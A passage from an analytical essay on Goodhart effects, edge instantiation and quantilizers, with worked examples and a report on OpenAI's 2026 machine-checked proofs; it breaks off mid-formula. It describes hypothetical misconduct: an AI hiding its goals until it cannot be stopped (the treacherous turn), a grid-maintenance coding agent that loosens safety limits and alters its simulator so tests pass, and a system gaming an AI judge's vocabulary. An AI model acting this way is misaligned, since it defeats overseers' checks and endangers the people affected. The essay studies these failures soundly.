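In the adversarial kind of Goodhart effect, another agent with different goals breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. The usual example is a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to kill them.

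Gao and colleagues described how a causal Goodhart effect could arise in a reward model. If informative answers also tend to be long, the model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart effects in their 2022 experiments, because their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves they had measured might not hold for stronger models.

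### Two ways for an extreme score to mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two mechanisms behind the extremal kind. They call one model insufficiency: the proxy is a simplification that works well enough in the region where people observed it. Suppose a farmer tries doses of up to 10 kilograms of fertilizer on a plot. The true gain in the harvest from s kilograms is

G(s) = s − s²/100

At 10 kilograms the squared term reduces the gain from 10 units to 9, so the farmer might well conclude that each kilogram adds about one unit. A machine that maximizes this proxy will use all 120 kilograms available. The proxy predicts a gain of 120 units, but the plot yields 24 units less than it would with no fertilizer.

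The other mechanism is a change in regime, where people have learned the correct relationship for the region they observed but a different one applies elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to withstand. Its readings may predict storm damage perfectly up to that limit and badly beyond it. The farmer could have found the squared term by measuring small doses more carefully, because the same formula applies at every dose. But no number of readings in moderate winds would show how the gauge behaves in a hurricane.

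*Embedded Agency* relates the difference between the regressional and extremal kinds to that between interpolation (estimating values within the range of one's data) and extrapolation beyond it. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. The change is not always sharp, though. The farmer's losses grow smoothly, so someone who raised the dose in small steps would see them in time.

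### Unforeseen maxima

Arbital, the wiki that published Yudkowsky's page on edge instantiation, has names for two related problems. *Unforeseen maximum* describes a mistake that designers make before building anything. They consider a set of options, find that the one with the highest proxy score is also good by their own standards, and conclude that a machine that maximizes the score will do good. But the machine searches a larger set of options, which contains one that scores higher and is much worse.

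The page's example is a talk that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He proposed that the best objective for an AI was to maximize the gain in compression of its sensory data over time. An observer who discovers a law of nature can describe many observations with one short rule, so Schmidhuber expected the objective to motivate science and art. In the discussion afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could score much more easily by building a device that encrypts a long string of zeros and later reveals the key. The encrypted string looks random, so the AI cannot compress it until it has the key, when it can describe the whole string in a few words. A million encrypted zeros would give a gain of almost a million bits, and the device could repeat this forever.

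Schmidhuber had only imagined an AI doing science in pursuit of compression. Arbital suggests that people overlook options like the encryption device because, when they search for ways to achieve an objective, they look for ones they would like.

A maximum can be unforeseen without being extreme. Edge instantiation is the further claim that the maximum tends to be extreme. A designer who knows the story of the sorcerer's apprentice can foresee the flood, but flooding is still a weird way to fill a cauldron. The optimum of Wahi's proxy B might surprise the proxy's designers, but it isn't unusual, since the reference already produced that worthless output half the time.

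### Context disasters

Arbital's *Context disaster* uses the term for cases where an AI behaves well during development but not at a later stage, when it is more capable or less confined. The page compares this to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about further draws from that barrel, but not about draws from another.

The page divides the foreseeable cases into three classes. "More options, more problems" covers the smile-maximizer, which pleases people only until it can build molecular faces. In a treacherous turn, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI already knows that its goals differ from its makers' and behaves as they wish until they can no longer stop it. "Revving into the red" covers systems that break down in some other way when they do more computation. For example, an AI that gives simple hypotheses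 about the universe more weight might behave sensibly while it considers only ordinary ones, but later think of universes so vast that tiny probabilities of enormous effects dominate its decisions, even though nobody has given it any new power to act.

These arguments are a reply to what the philosopher John Danaher called the safety test objection, the claim that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should establish that an AI is friendly. Yudkowsky compares a strategic AI to a con man. A person who hands over five-dollar bills on Tuesday gives no evidence of being honest with a billion dollars on Wednesday, because a con man would do the same. Danaher worried that on this view no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agrees that short-term behaviour cannot rule one out, but thinks a record of the AI's reasoning might show its first intention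 to deceive. His argument is weaker when the system being tested cannot model its testers. In that case, good behaviour is evidence about the options the system had, and only new options remain in doubt.

"More options, more problems" has the same formal structure as an unforeseen maximum, but the smaller set of options is different. It contains what the AI could do during development in "more options, more problems", and what the designers thought of in an unforeseen maximum.

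### Where each occurs without the other

A Goodhart effect requires a relationship between proxy and goal that held and then failed. Edge instantiation requires only that the objective's maximum be a weird case, even if nobody ever observed the proxy tracking anything. The two come apart in both directions:

| Case | Proxy tracked the goal among ordinary solutions | Chosen solution is extreme | Description |
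|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular smiley-faces | yes | yes | both |
| Basketball team picked by height | yes, loosely | no | Goodhart effect only |
| AI that computes digits of pi | no | yes | edge instantiation only |
| Wahi's proxy B | no | no | neither |

Edge instantiation and Goodhart effects overlap in extremal Goodhart. People who smile are usually happy, so smiles are a fair guide to happiness among ordinary solutions. But the solution that maximizes smiles is bizarre, and in it smiles no longer indicate happiness.

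Picking players by height produces a somewhat disappointing team of tall people, but not a weird one. The long answers that Gao and colleagues describe aren't weird either, and when errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually belongs to an ordinary option. In contrast, nobody thought that the number of known digits of pi measured human welfare. When an AI converts everything into computers to find more digits, the result is terrible because the objective has its maximum there, not because a statistical relationship collapsed.

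*Context disaster* uses a broader definition, calling edge instantiation "a special case of Goodhart's Curse". The curse is that the option with the highest proxy score tends to be one whose score exceeds its true value by an unusually large amount. This requires an error in the proxy, but it doesn't require that the proxy ever worked. Even the AI that computes digits of pi therefore suffers from Goodhart's Curse, though not from a Goodhart effect as Manheim and Garrabrant define it. The broader usage is fine, but it hides a practical difference. If the proxy once tracked true value, designers have data on that relationship and can watch it weaken as optimization increases, as Gao and colleagues did. Without such data, they can find the problem only by thinking about the objective's maximum.

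The boundary is less sharp than the table suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition does not require anyone to have observed the relationship. Scientists and artists may gain more compression than other people, in which case Schmidhuber's proxy did track something valuable in ordinary life. The encryption device would then be an extremal Goodhart effect as well as an unforeseen maximum. To settle this, someone would have to specify which population of ordinary solutions they mean and measure the relationship there.

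### A two-step test

A two-step test, called here the repair and the ban, more directly addresses what designers should change, since the correct name for a failure does not tell them that.

- **Repair.** Let the machine choose solutions as extreme as before, but correct the fault in the objective.
- **Ban.** Restore the faulty objective, and bar every solution whose probability under the reference distribution is below some limit.

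If a change removes the harm, it was a sufficient cure. The repair has to be a specific correction that designers could make, such as adding a missing variable. Replacing the proxy with the true objective would succeed every time, because the misspecification explanation is nearly true by definition. A specific correction can fail, since the machine may find a similar loophole near the one the designers closed.

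Both steps help the farmer's plot, but the second helps more. Barring doses above 10 kilograms, the most the farmer had tried, gives a gain of 9 units. Adding the squared term to the objective makes the machine use 50 kilograms, which gives a gain of 25. That dose is five times as large, so the solution is still extreme, but it no longer does harm.

If a basketball team is chosen by height, measuring how well the candidates play instead would give a better team. Barring exceptionally tall candidates would probably make the team worse, because taller players are still better on average unless the relationship breaks down at extreme heights.

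### The test on an example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example simple enough to calculate both steps exactly. A language model can produce three outputs. Each has an acceptability, the probability that it is a good answer, and a spurious score for a feature that the reward model has wrongly learned to reward. The proxy is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

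| Output | Reference probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before any optimization, the mean acceptability is 0.743, and the proxy's correlation with acceptability is about 0.88 under the reference distribution. But the hack, the worst of the three outputs, has the highest proxy score by 0.02.

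Gans derives the policy that RLHF with a KL penalty leads to, and it has the same form as the Boltzmann optimizer. The optimization power k is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty, so a lighter penalty means more power:

| Optimization power k | Probability of the hack | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.743 |
| 29 | 0.07 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.555 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.404 |

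At first the optimizer mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, because the gap between their scores is large. The gap between the good answer and the hack is only a seventh as wide, so it has little effect until the power is high. Mean acceptability peaks at about 0.862, falls below its starting level at a power of about 121, and then approaches 0.4. This is an extremal Goodhart effect, because score and acceptability were strongly related among ordinary outputs but not at the top of the scale.

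Even a partial repair works. If the weight on acceptability rises from 0.6 to 0.62 and the weight on the spurious score falls to 0.38, the good answer scores 0.634 and the hack scores 0.628. Unlimited optimization then leads to the good answer, even though the proxy still rewards the spurious feature and the hack is still available.

Banning outputs with a reference probability below 0.05 also works, because only the two common answers remain. The faulty proxy ranks those correctly, so the machine settles on the good one and mean acceptability approaches 0.9.

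Either change alone prevents the harm, so the example does not favour one explanation of it over the other. The optimizer chooses the hack only because the proxy overrates it and because the optimizer is free to move far from the reference. To repair the proxy, designers must know that the spurious feature exists and roughly how much the proxy overvalues it. To ban rare outputs, they need only the reference probabilities and a proxy that is accurate on common outputs. But in a real language model, almost every long answer is rare. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in 10^60. A ban on rare outputs would therefore exclude nearly everything unless someone first grouped similar answers together, and the result would depend on the grouping.

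Gans also mentions a failure that the test might misclassify as a Goodhart effect. If the relationship between the spurious feature and acceptability differs between the preference data and deployment, the proxy can get worse without any further optimization. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, this is not a Goodhart effect, because a change in the world made the proxy worse.

### The test on the railway junction

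The test gives a different result at the railway junction that Cross and colleagues describe, where the proxy's only mistake is to give the crash the highest score. Repairing the proxy means correcting that one score. The best setting then sends both trains straight on, with a value of 0.9.

The ban does not prevent the crash. Cross and colleagues measure disagreement under a uniform distribution, which gives each of the four settings a probability of one quarter. The crash is no rarer than the safe settings, so any limit on rarity that excludes it also excludes them. If all four settings are allowed, the machine still chooses the crash because the score is faulty.

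With all four settings equally likely, the correlation between the proxy and human value is about −0.13, even though three of the four scores are exactly right. The failure is not a Goodhart effect, because there was no positive correlation to break down. The crash results from one wrong score, and it is not extreme in the sense of being improbable.

Suppose instead that the reference distribution describes human signallers, who send both trains straight on nine times in ten, delay one of them on nearly all other occasions, and cause a crash once in a million. The same proxy now correlates almost perfectly with human value. The failure becomes an extremal Goodhart effect, and a ban on rare settings prevents the crash. The repair works the same way under either distribution. Anyone who reports that limiting a system to familiar solutions would have prevented a failure therefore needs to define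 "familiar".

### A failure from practice

A documented failure is harder to classify than an invented one, because nobody has a full list of the options and their probabilities. In a case Wahi cited in 2026, for example, a revised prompt led a system to adopt an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which won it more approval without making it more precise at its actual task.

The case most resembles a causal Goodhart effect, because something changed the proxy, the judge's approval, by some means other than changing the quality of the work. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, it is closer to the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, than to the strong form, in which it does harm. It does not look like edge instantiation, because an explanation in the judge's favourite words is not a weird object.

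The published figures do not show whether approval had tracked precision before the revision. If it had not, there was no relationship to collapse, and the case would be closer to Wahi's proxy B. Finding out would require comparing the judge's verdicts with the correctness of individual explanations under the old prompt. The figures also do not show whether the effect was causal or adversarial, which depends on whether the revision was an attempt to win the judge's approval at the expense of the system's task.

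The repair step of the test would probably succeed, because a judge that ignored vocabulary would no longer reward the change. The effect of a ban on unusual wording depends on how often the system used the judge's vocabulary under the old prompt. The ban would have blocked the change if the system hardly ever used that vocabulary, but not if it often did. The published approval rates are compatible with either case.

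## Whether extreme solutions are dangerous when the objective is right

Each repair to an objective may leave another fault in it. But suppose the designers have corrected every fault, so that the machine maximizes the true objective V itself. The option x* that it chooses then satisfies

V(x*) ≥ V(x) for every available option x

because that is what maximizing means. It makes no difference whether x* is common or rare, or whether anyone foresaw it. If the designers dislike strange surroundings, or object to some ways of reaching a good result, V already counts that against an option. Cross and colleagues rely on this fact in one of their proofs. No objective can be catastrophic for itself, since optimizing it raises its own average towards the maximum. Small errors hardly change the conclusion, because an objective that is wrong by at most ε everywhere costs at most 2ε.

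This is the simplest argument against the extremity explanation, but it assumes that the machine chooses outcomes, when it can only choose actions and predict their results. It also assumes that everyone affected has the same V. Some arguments for fearing extreme solutions rely on these assumptions being false, while others are really about wrong objectives.

### Fragile values

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagines minds that have nearly every human value but lack one. A mind without boredom might spend the rest of time replaying a single highly optimized experience. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but not the things those feelings are about, would keep feeling that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another might make real discoveries with no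 consciousness to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks several omissions would each destroy all the value of the future, though not every omission would.

Elsewhere he suggests that the point is more general. He says that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by an AI using the mutated version would fall off rapidly. Carlsmith quotes this and also cites the researcher Katja Grace's reply that the examples in the essay are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong.

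Other small mistakes do little harm. *On the fragility of values*, a post on Less Wrong, considers a machine that maximizes U + W, where U is all of human value and W is something added by accident. Suppose W counts paperclips but can contribute at most one unit. The machine will sacrifice human value only to gain paperclip value, and it can gain at most one unit, so it sacrifices at most one unit of U. If the best possible world scores 1,000 on U, the machine's world scores at least 999. The post concludes that values are reasonably robust once they are fully specified, and fragile only in their initial definition.

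Each mind in Yudkowsky's essay lacks some human value, so the essay is about wrong objectives. Because most possible futures are worthless, a machine with the wrong goal is unlikely to reach a good future by luck. This argument doesn't apply to a machine with the right goal, because it isn't relying on luck.

### Competence in pursuit of an uninformed goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy put the same idea into mathematics in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare two robots that know nothing about what people want. A randomly initialized neural network controls the first robot's joints, so it falls over and lies there harmlessly. The second is superintelligent, understands its surroundings perfectly, and maximizes the score that a randomly initialized network assigns to camera images. It will do everything it can to produce high-scoring images. The result is probably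 a disaster, since the world it makes may look nothing like the present one.

The contemporary value is what people can expect from the best uninformed policy, which is roughly what they have before any AI acts. The primordial value is what they can expect when a capable agent maximizes the best uninformed goal. Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to zero and that the contemporary value is well above it. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two.

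Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the utility keeps its existing grid. If it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a code change accepted. But if it competently minimizes recorded outages while passing periodic simulation tests, it may loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would reduce recorded outages but raise the risk of a huge blackout.

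Theorem 1 of the paper gives the amount of information that the designers must put into the proxy objective P to avoid this:

I(V; P) ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

The left side is the mutual information between the true objective, V, and the proxy, P, which is the number of bits about V that P contains. Any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct P must be at least this long. On the right, t is the safety threshold, and b is the baseline, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result behind it. The attainability, a, is the highest chance of any outcome, where an outcome's chance is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that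 lands heads with probability b.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximizes P exactly, and that the designers fixed P without knowing which environment the agent would meet. It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution and are independent of which outcomes the environment makes attainable. The result must be at least as good as the threshold on average.

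With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.33 bits. Dividing this by an attainability of one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

The multiplication makes sense if one imagines a million separate lists of outcomes, only one of which will be available to the agent. The designers write the objective before they know which list that will be. The agent will choose whatever the proxy ranks highest on the available list, so the proxy must rank a good outcome first on a typical list. Each list requires another 2.33 bits because information about the outcomes on one list is no help in ranking the outcomes on the others.

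It is easy to store 2.3 million bits, which take up about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Collecting them from human judgements would be harder, because a choice between two answers supplies at most one bit. The designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in the largest set that Aouad and colleagues used.

Marklund and colleagues estimate a far larger figure for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome, a complete record of the prompts, data and logs the agent will see, might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designers would have to list millions or billions of them, which would take millions or billions of terabytes.

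This estimate uses a much lower baseline in the formula. With a threshold of 0.5, each halving of b adds only about half a bit per list, so reaching a terabyte per list requires b to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Good records might be that rare among all conceivable ones, because nearly every possible string of data is noise, but a short rule can exclude noise. The theorem does not account for such rules because it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

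Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version for outcomes that fall into groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The formula is unchanged except that a now refers to groups. They argue that a would still be tiny, assuming that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. That seems doubtful for broad groups. "The grid runs normally all year" covers very many possible records, and a capable agent could nearly always achieve one of them. If a single group were attainable half the time, the bound would fall to 4.7 bits.

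The true figure, however large, is the amount of information needed to get the objective right. A proxy identical to the true objective meets the bound because it contains all of that objective's information, and a perfectly competent agent that maximized it would get the best result available. The theorem therefore does not contradict the plain argument, but it gives a reason to expect that designers will rarely be in the situation that argument describes. Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting capabilities for that reason, since a limited agent can do some good even with a poorly informed goal.

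### The right objective and wrong predictions

A machine with the true objective still has to predict what each plan will lead to. It ranks plans by predicted value, which is true value plus an error. The arithmetic is the same as for a faulty proxy, except that the error comes from the machine's beliefs about the world.

For example, a machine might have one familiar plan worth 10, whose value it predicts exactly, and 100 unfamiliar plans worth 5 each, whose values it predicts with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 4. The best-looking unfamiliar plan will seem worth about 15, so the machine will choose it and get 5. With 1,000 unfamiliar plans, the best will seem worth about 18, and the machine will still get 5.

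A machine with accurate estimates of its prediction errors and of what unfamiliar plans are usually worth would discount its predictions for those plans and keep the familiar one. It can get these estimates only by comparing its predictions with what happens, and it has the fewest chances to do so for the plans least like anything it has tried.

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, failed for a similar reason. Its designers had the right objective, an economical bridge that would stay up. The deck was 8 feet deep on a main span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1 to 350, much more slender than earlier long suspension bridges. The designers had treated the wind as a steady sideways push. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting until it tore apart.

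Wrong predictions are an exception to the claim that harm comes only from a misspecified objective. One could call a mistaken prediction a misspecified score, since the machine did maximize something other than true value. But rewording the objective would not have saved the bridge, whereas wind tunnel tests on a model might have. This supports the intermediate position, because slenderness was dangerous only where it went beyond what engineers understood.

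### Plans that nobody can check

Even when a machine has the right objective and accurate predictions, its overseers must usually still decide whether to trust its plan. They see an unfamiliar plan with a high score, which is also what they would see if the objective were wrong.

Suppose people are 90 per cent sure that a machine has the right objective. The machine proposes an unfamiliar plan that gains 10 if the objective is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong, while an ordinary plan gains 5 for certain. The unfamiliar plan has an expected value of 9 − 100 = −91, so they should refuse it. In the 90 per cent of cases where the objective is right, they gain 5 less by refusing.

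Now suppose the overseers have a test that passes every good plan and catches 99 in 100 bad ones, and they use the ordinary plan whenever the test catches a bad one. The expected value of trying the unfamiliar plan rises to about 8.5, higher than the ordinary plan's. Only the overseers' information has changed, not the machine, the plan or the objective. A lack of checks makes it unwise to accept extreme solutions, but it does not make the solutions bad.

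Checking a solution can be hard even when everyone agrees on the goal. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by experts in their fields. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) the company wrote that correctness in such problems "is hard to establish without expert review".

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Yudkowsky ends his essay by warning that if the creatures that hold human values disappear, those values will not return, because there will be "nothing left to want to bring" them back.

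Whether a plan is worth trying can depend on whether people can reverse it. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of making each year of the next century one unit better, and a 10 per cent chance of making each year ten units worse. If people notice the failure and reverse the plan after a year, its expected value is 90 − 1 = 89. If they can't reverse it, its expected value is 90 − 100 = −10.

An objective that scores the whole century includes this loss, so a machine with the true objective and accurate probabilities would reject the irreversible version. Irreversibility therefore adds no separate way for the right objective to go wrong, but it increases the harm from any errors that remain in the objective or the predictions. It also removes the option of stopping when things get worse, which Neth's chill optimization depends on.

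A solution's danger also has little to do with how unfamiliar it is. Hunters have exterminated species by ordinary methods, and even the strangest move in a board game does no lasting damage.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

The argument about gambles is the hardest to answer by improving the objective or the predictions. Suppose the true value of an outcome is the number of people it saves. One plan saves 1,000 people for certain. Another has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion, and otherwise saves nobody. The second plan's expected value is 10,000 people, so a machine that maximizes expected value chooses it and almost certainly saves no one.

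Cross and colleagues define an optimizer in a way that excludes such gambles, but they note that philosophers disagree about whether the gambles are undesirable. Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that a coherent system of values requires people to accept them, and Bottomley and Williamson published a direct rebuttal in 2025.

One of Wilkinson's arguments is that anyone who prefers a sure benefit to a tiny chance of an enormous one must either turn down a very attractive trade or deny that a series of improvements is itself an improvement. Most people would give up a sure benefit for a 99 per cent chance of one ten times as large. They then have the same reason to give up another hundredth of their chance for a further tenfold increase. After 2,062 such trades, the chance is about one in a billion. If each trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, the last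 gamble must be better than the sure benefit.

The chain also breaks if value has an upper limit, because the prize cannot keep growing tenfold. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, a gamble that otherwise ends at 0 must succeed more than half the time to beat a certain 0.5. Under such a limit, a machine may still use a trivial amount of its resources for a tiny chance of a real improvement, but it would not sacrifice a good result for that chance.

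Whether to impose a limit depends on what people value. If saving twice as many lives is always twice as good, a limit makes the objective wrong. If people would rather be confident of a decent result, a machine that maximizes expected lives saved has the wrong objective, even if it counts lives accurately. In either case, practical machines have another reason for caution, because nobody can easily tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. With the smaller chance, the gamble above would save 10 people on average, not 10,000.

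### One person's ideal and another's

The plain argument shows that x* is best according to V, and V is somebody's objective. Carlsmith asks in *An Even Deeper Atheism* whether a future that one person has optimized would be any good to someone else.

Some of his friends, he says, would be content with repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences in a machine that had no contact with reality. Yudkowsky uses these same futures as examples of lost value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, share most of their outlook with negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Even classical utilitarians might disagree with each other over the exact definition of pleasure. Egoists have a simpler version of the same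 problem, because each wants things for themselves.

One reply is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions but does not correct goals in the same way. Yudkowsky was explaining how an AI might go wrong as it reflects on its values, and Carlsmith asks why the same would not happen to a person.

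How much a difference in values matters depends on the kind of difference. A woman and a man might be deciding how to split 100 units of resources between music and gardens. She values each unit spent on music at 1 and each unit spent on gardens at 0.9, and he has the reverse preference. Her ideal, all music, is worth 100 to her and 90 to him, so he loses little. But if she cares only about the feeling of friendship and he cares only about having friends, they will agree about nearly everything in ordinary life, because the feeling and the friends usually go together. Her ideal is a machine that supplies the feeling without the friends, which is worth nothing to him.

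Carlsmith does not accept that small differences in values are always ruinous. If they were, nobody could trust any other person with great power, or even trust themselves after a book had slightly changed their mind. He thinks a great many people would make a future far better than paperclips. He suggests that the problem is partly about the balance of power. People with different values live together reasonably well because nobody can impose an ideal on everyone else. But he adds that several powerful agents are not enough if they are all indifferent to people.

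A commenter on the essay objects that if adding agents with different values were always bad for existing agents, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. He doubts that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though he would have a larger share of power, so he concludes that the argument is probably wrong.

Extremity matters here because people with different principles disagree most about cases far from ordinary life. But when someone suffers from another person's ideal, the objective is wrong by the sufferer's own standard. The harm also occurs only if the optimizer controls something both people care about.

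### Solutions that were strange and good

Some solutions that were extreme on a clear measure turned out well, which counts against these arguments. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line, which commentators at first took for a mistake. DeepMind's researchers later reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. That is a rarity of 13.3 bits, the same as flooding the workshop in the cauldron example. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

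A win is only weak evidence that any single move was good, but the example shows that a rare move can be harmless. The rules of Go define winning completely, so the program had the right objective, and nothing that happened on the board could affect anything outside the game.

AlphaGo also made wrong predictions in the same match. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was one that AlphaGo had likewise given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. The program answered badly, its estimate of its winning chances did not drop until about eight moves later, and it lost. Its objective was still perfect, but it had misjudged an unfamiliar position.

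NASA's evolved antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites that flew in 2006, is a physical example. Engineers specified how the antenna should radiate, then used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to find a shape. It produced a few short wires bent at odd angles, like a mangled paper clip. An engineer would probably not have drawn this shape, but the physics of antennas is well understood, so the team could simulate the design accurately. They could also build it and measure its performance before launch. When the planned orbit changed, so did the antenna's requirements, and the engineers updated the objective and evolved a new design.

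In both cases the people in charge could state the goal almost completely and test the result with little risk, since failure would have meant losing a game or a prototype. These conditions better explain why the solutions were safe than how unfamiliar the solutions were.

### Formal proof as a check

Mathematical results can be checked more rigorously than by trial. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of intensive computation in ChatGPT Pro. The results are extreme in the sense that people had not found them, in some cases after years of trying. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre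 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions.

OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, however familiar it looks, so a reader who trusts Lean can rely on a strange proof that passes the check, even without trusting its author.

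About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof checked in Lean. Human readers have to check the rest, and some of those results had failed by the next day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to prove correct or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that Lean has not checked. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

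A proof that Lean has checked can still prove the wrong statement, because someone has to translate the original question into Lean. An error in that translation misspecifies the objective, even though the check itself is reliable. DeepMind invites contributors to *Formal Conjectures*, its collection of open problems stated in Lean, to correct "misformalisations", translations that don't match the original problem. Such mistakes are easy to make. For example, dividing by zero gives zero in Lean's main mathematical library, so a careless translation of a conjecture may be provable for a trivial reason unrelated to the conjecture. A model that searched for any valid proof would find the trivial one.

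The written paper can also differ from the code. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the written solution and the Lean proof do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case Lean has checked the proof in the code, but the one in the paper has not yet been checked.

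| Result | Machine-checked proof | What the machine check left open |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August 2026 | all ten | credit for earlier ideas |
| About 42 per cent of the main October results | yes | novelty, importance and match with the original question |
| The other main October results | no | whether the proofs are correct |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | yes | the written version |
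| Yang–Mills theory, late October 2026 | none published | whether the proof is correct |

Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean code for the ten results in the first row contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The last row concerns a claim that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has given its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but has not published it, so outsiders cannot check it.

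OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but no one outside the company has confirmed how the model found its results. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate them. This doubt doesn't affect the Lean proofs, because their validity doesn't depend on how they were produced.

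Mathematicians want proofs that teach them something as well as being correct. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. If a company rewarded a model only for proofs that Lean accepts, the reward would leave out clarity, and the model would give it up wherever an obscure proof was easier to find. Axiom, a start-up that has had machine-checked proofs accepted by peer-reviewed journals, pairs each formal proof with one that people can read, as its founding mathematician Ken Ono explains in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

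## Remedies that keep solutions close to a reference

Few tasks have a checker as dependable as Lean. When designers can neither check a solution nor fully trust the objective, they can limit how far a machine departs from what people ordinarily do. Several methods do this, based on different assumptions about why extreme solutions are dangerous.

### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks its options by proxy score and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the reference. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer limited to options the reference might produce.

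The cauldron's three highest-scoring plans are the flood, standing guard and the fifth bucket, and their reference probabilities add up to exactly 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore chooses among these three and makes each ten times as likely as it is among apprentices. It pours five buckets on 90 per cent of nights, stands guard on 9.9 per cent and floods the workshop on 0.1 per cent. Suppose the flood does 1,000 units of damage that the score leaves out, and the other plans do none:

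| Machine | Chance of a flood | Expected damage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of the apprentices (q = 1) | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.9903 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.9934 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9970 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9999 |

Each row keeps to a general bound. Write ρ(x) for an option's reference probability, π(x) for the probability that the quantilizer gives it, and c(x) for the hidden damage, which is never negative. The quantilizer divides the probability of the options it keeps by q and drops the rest, so for every option

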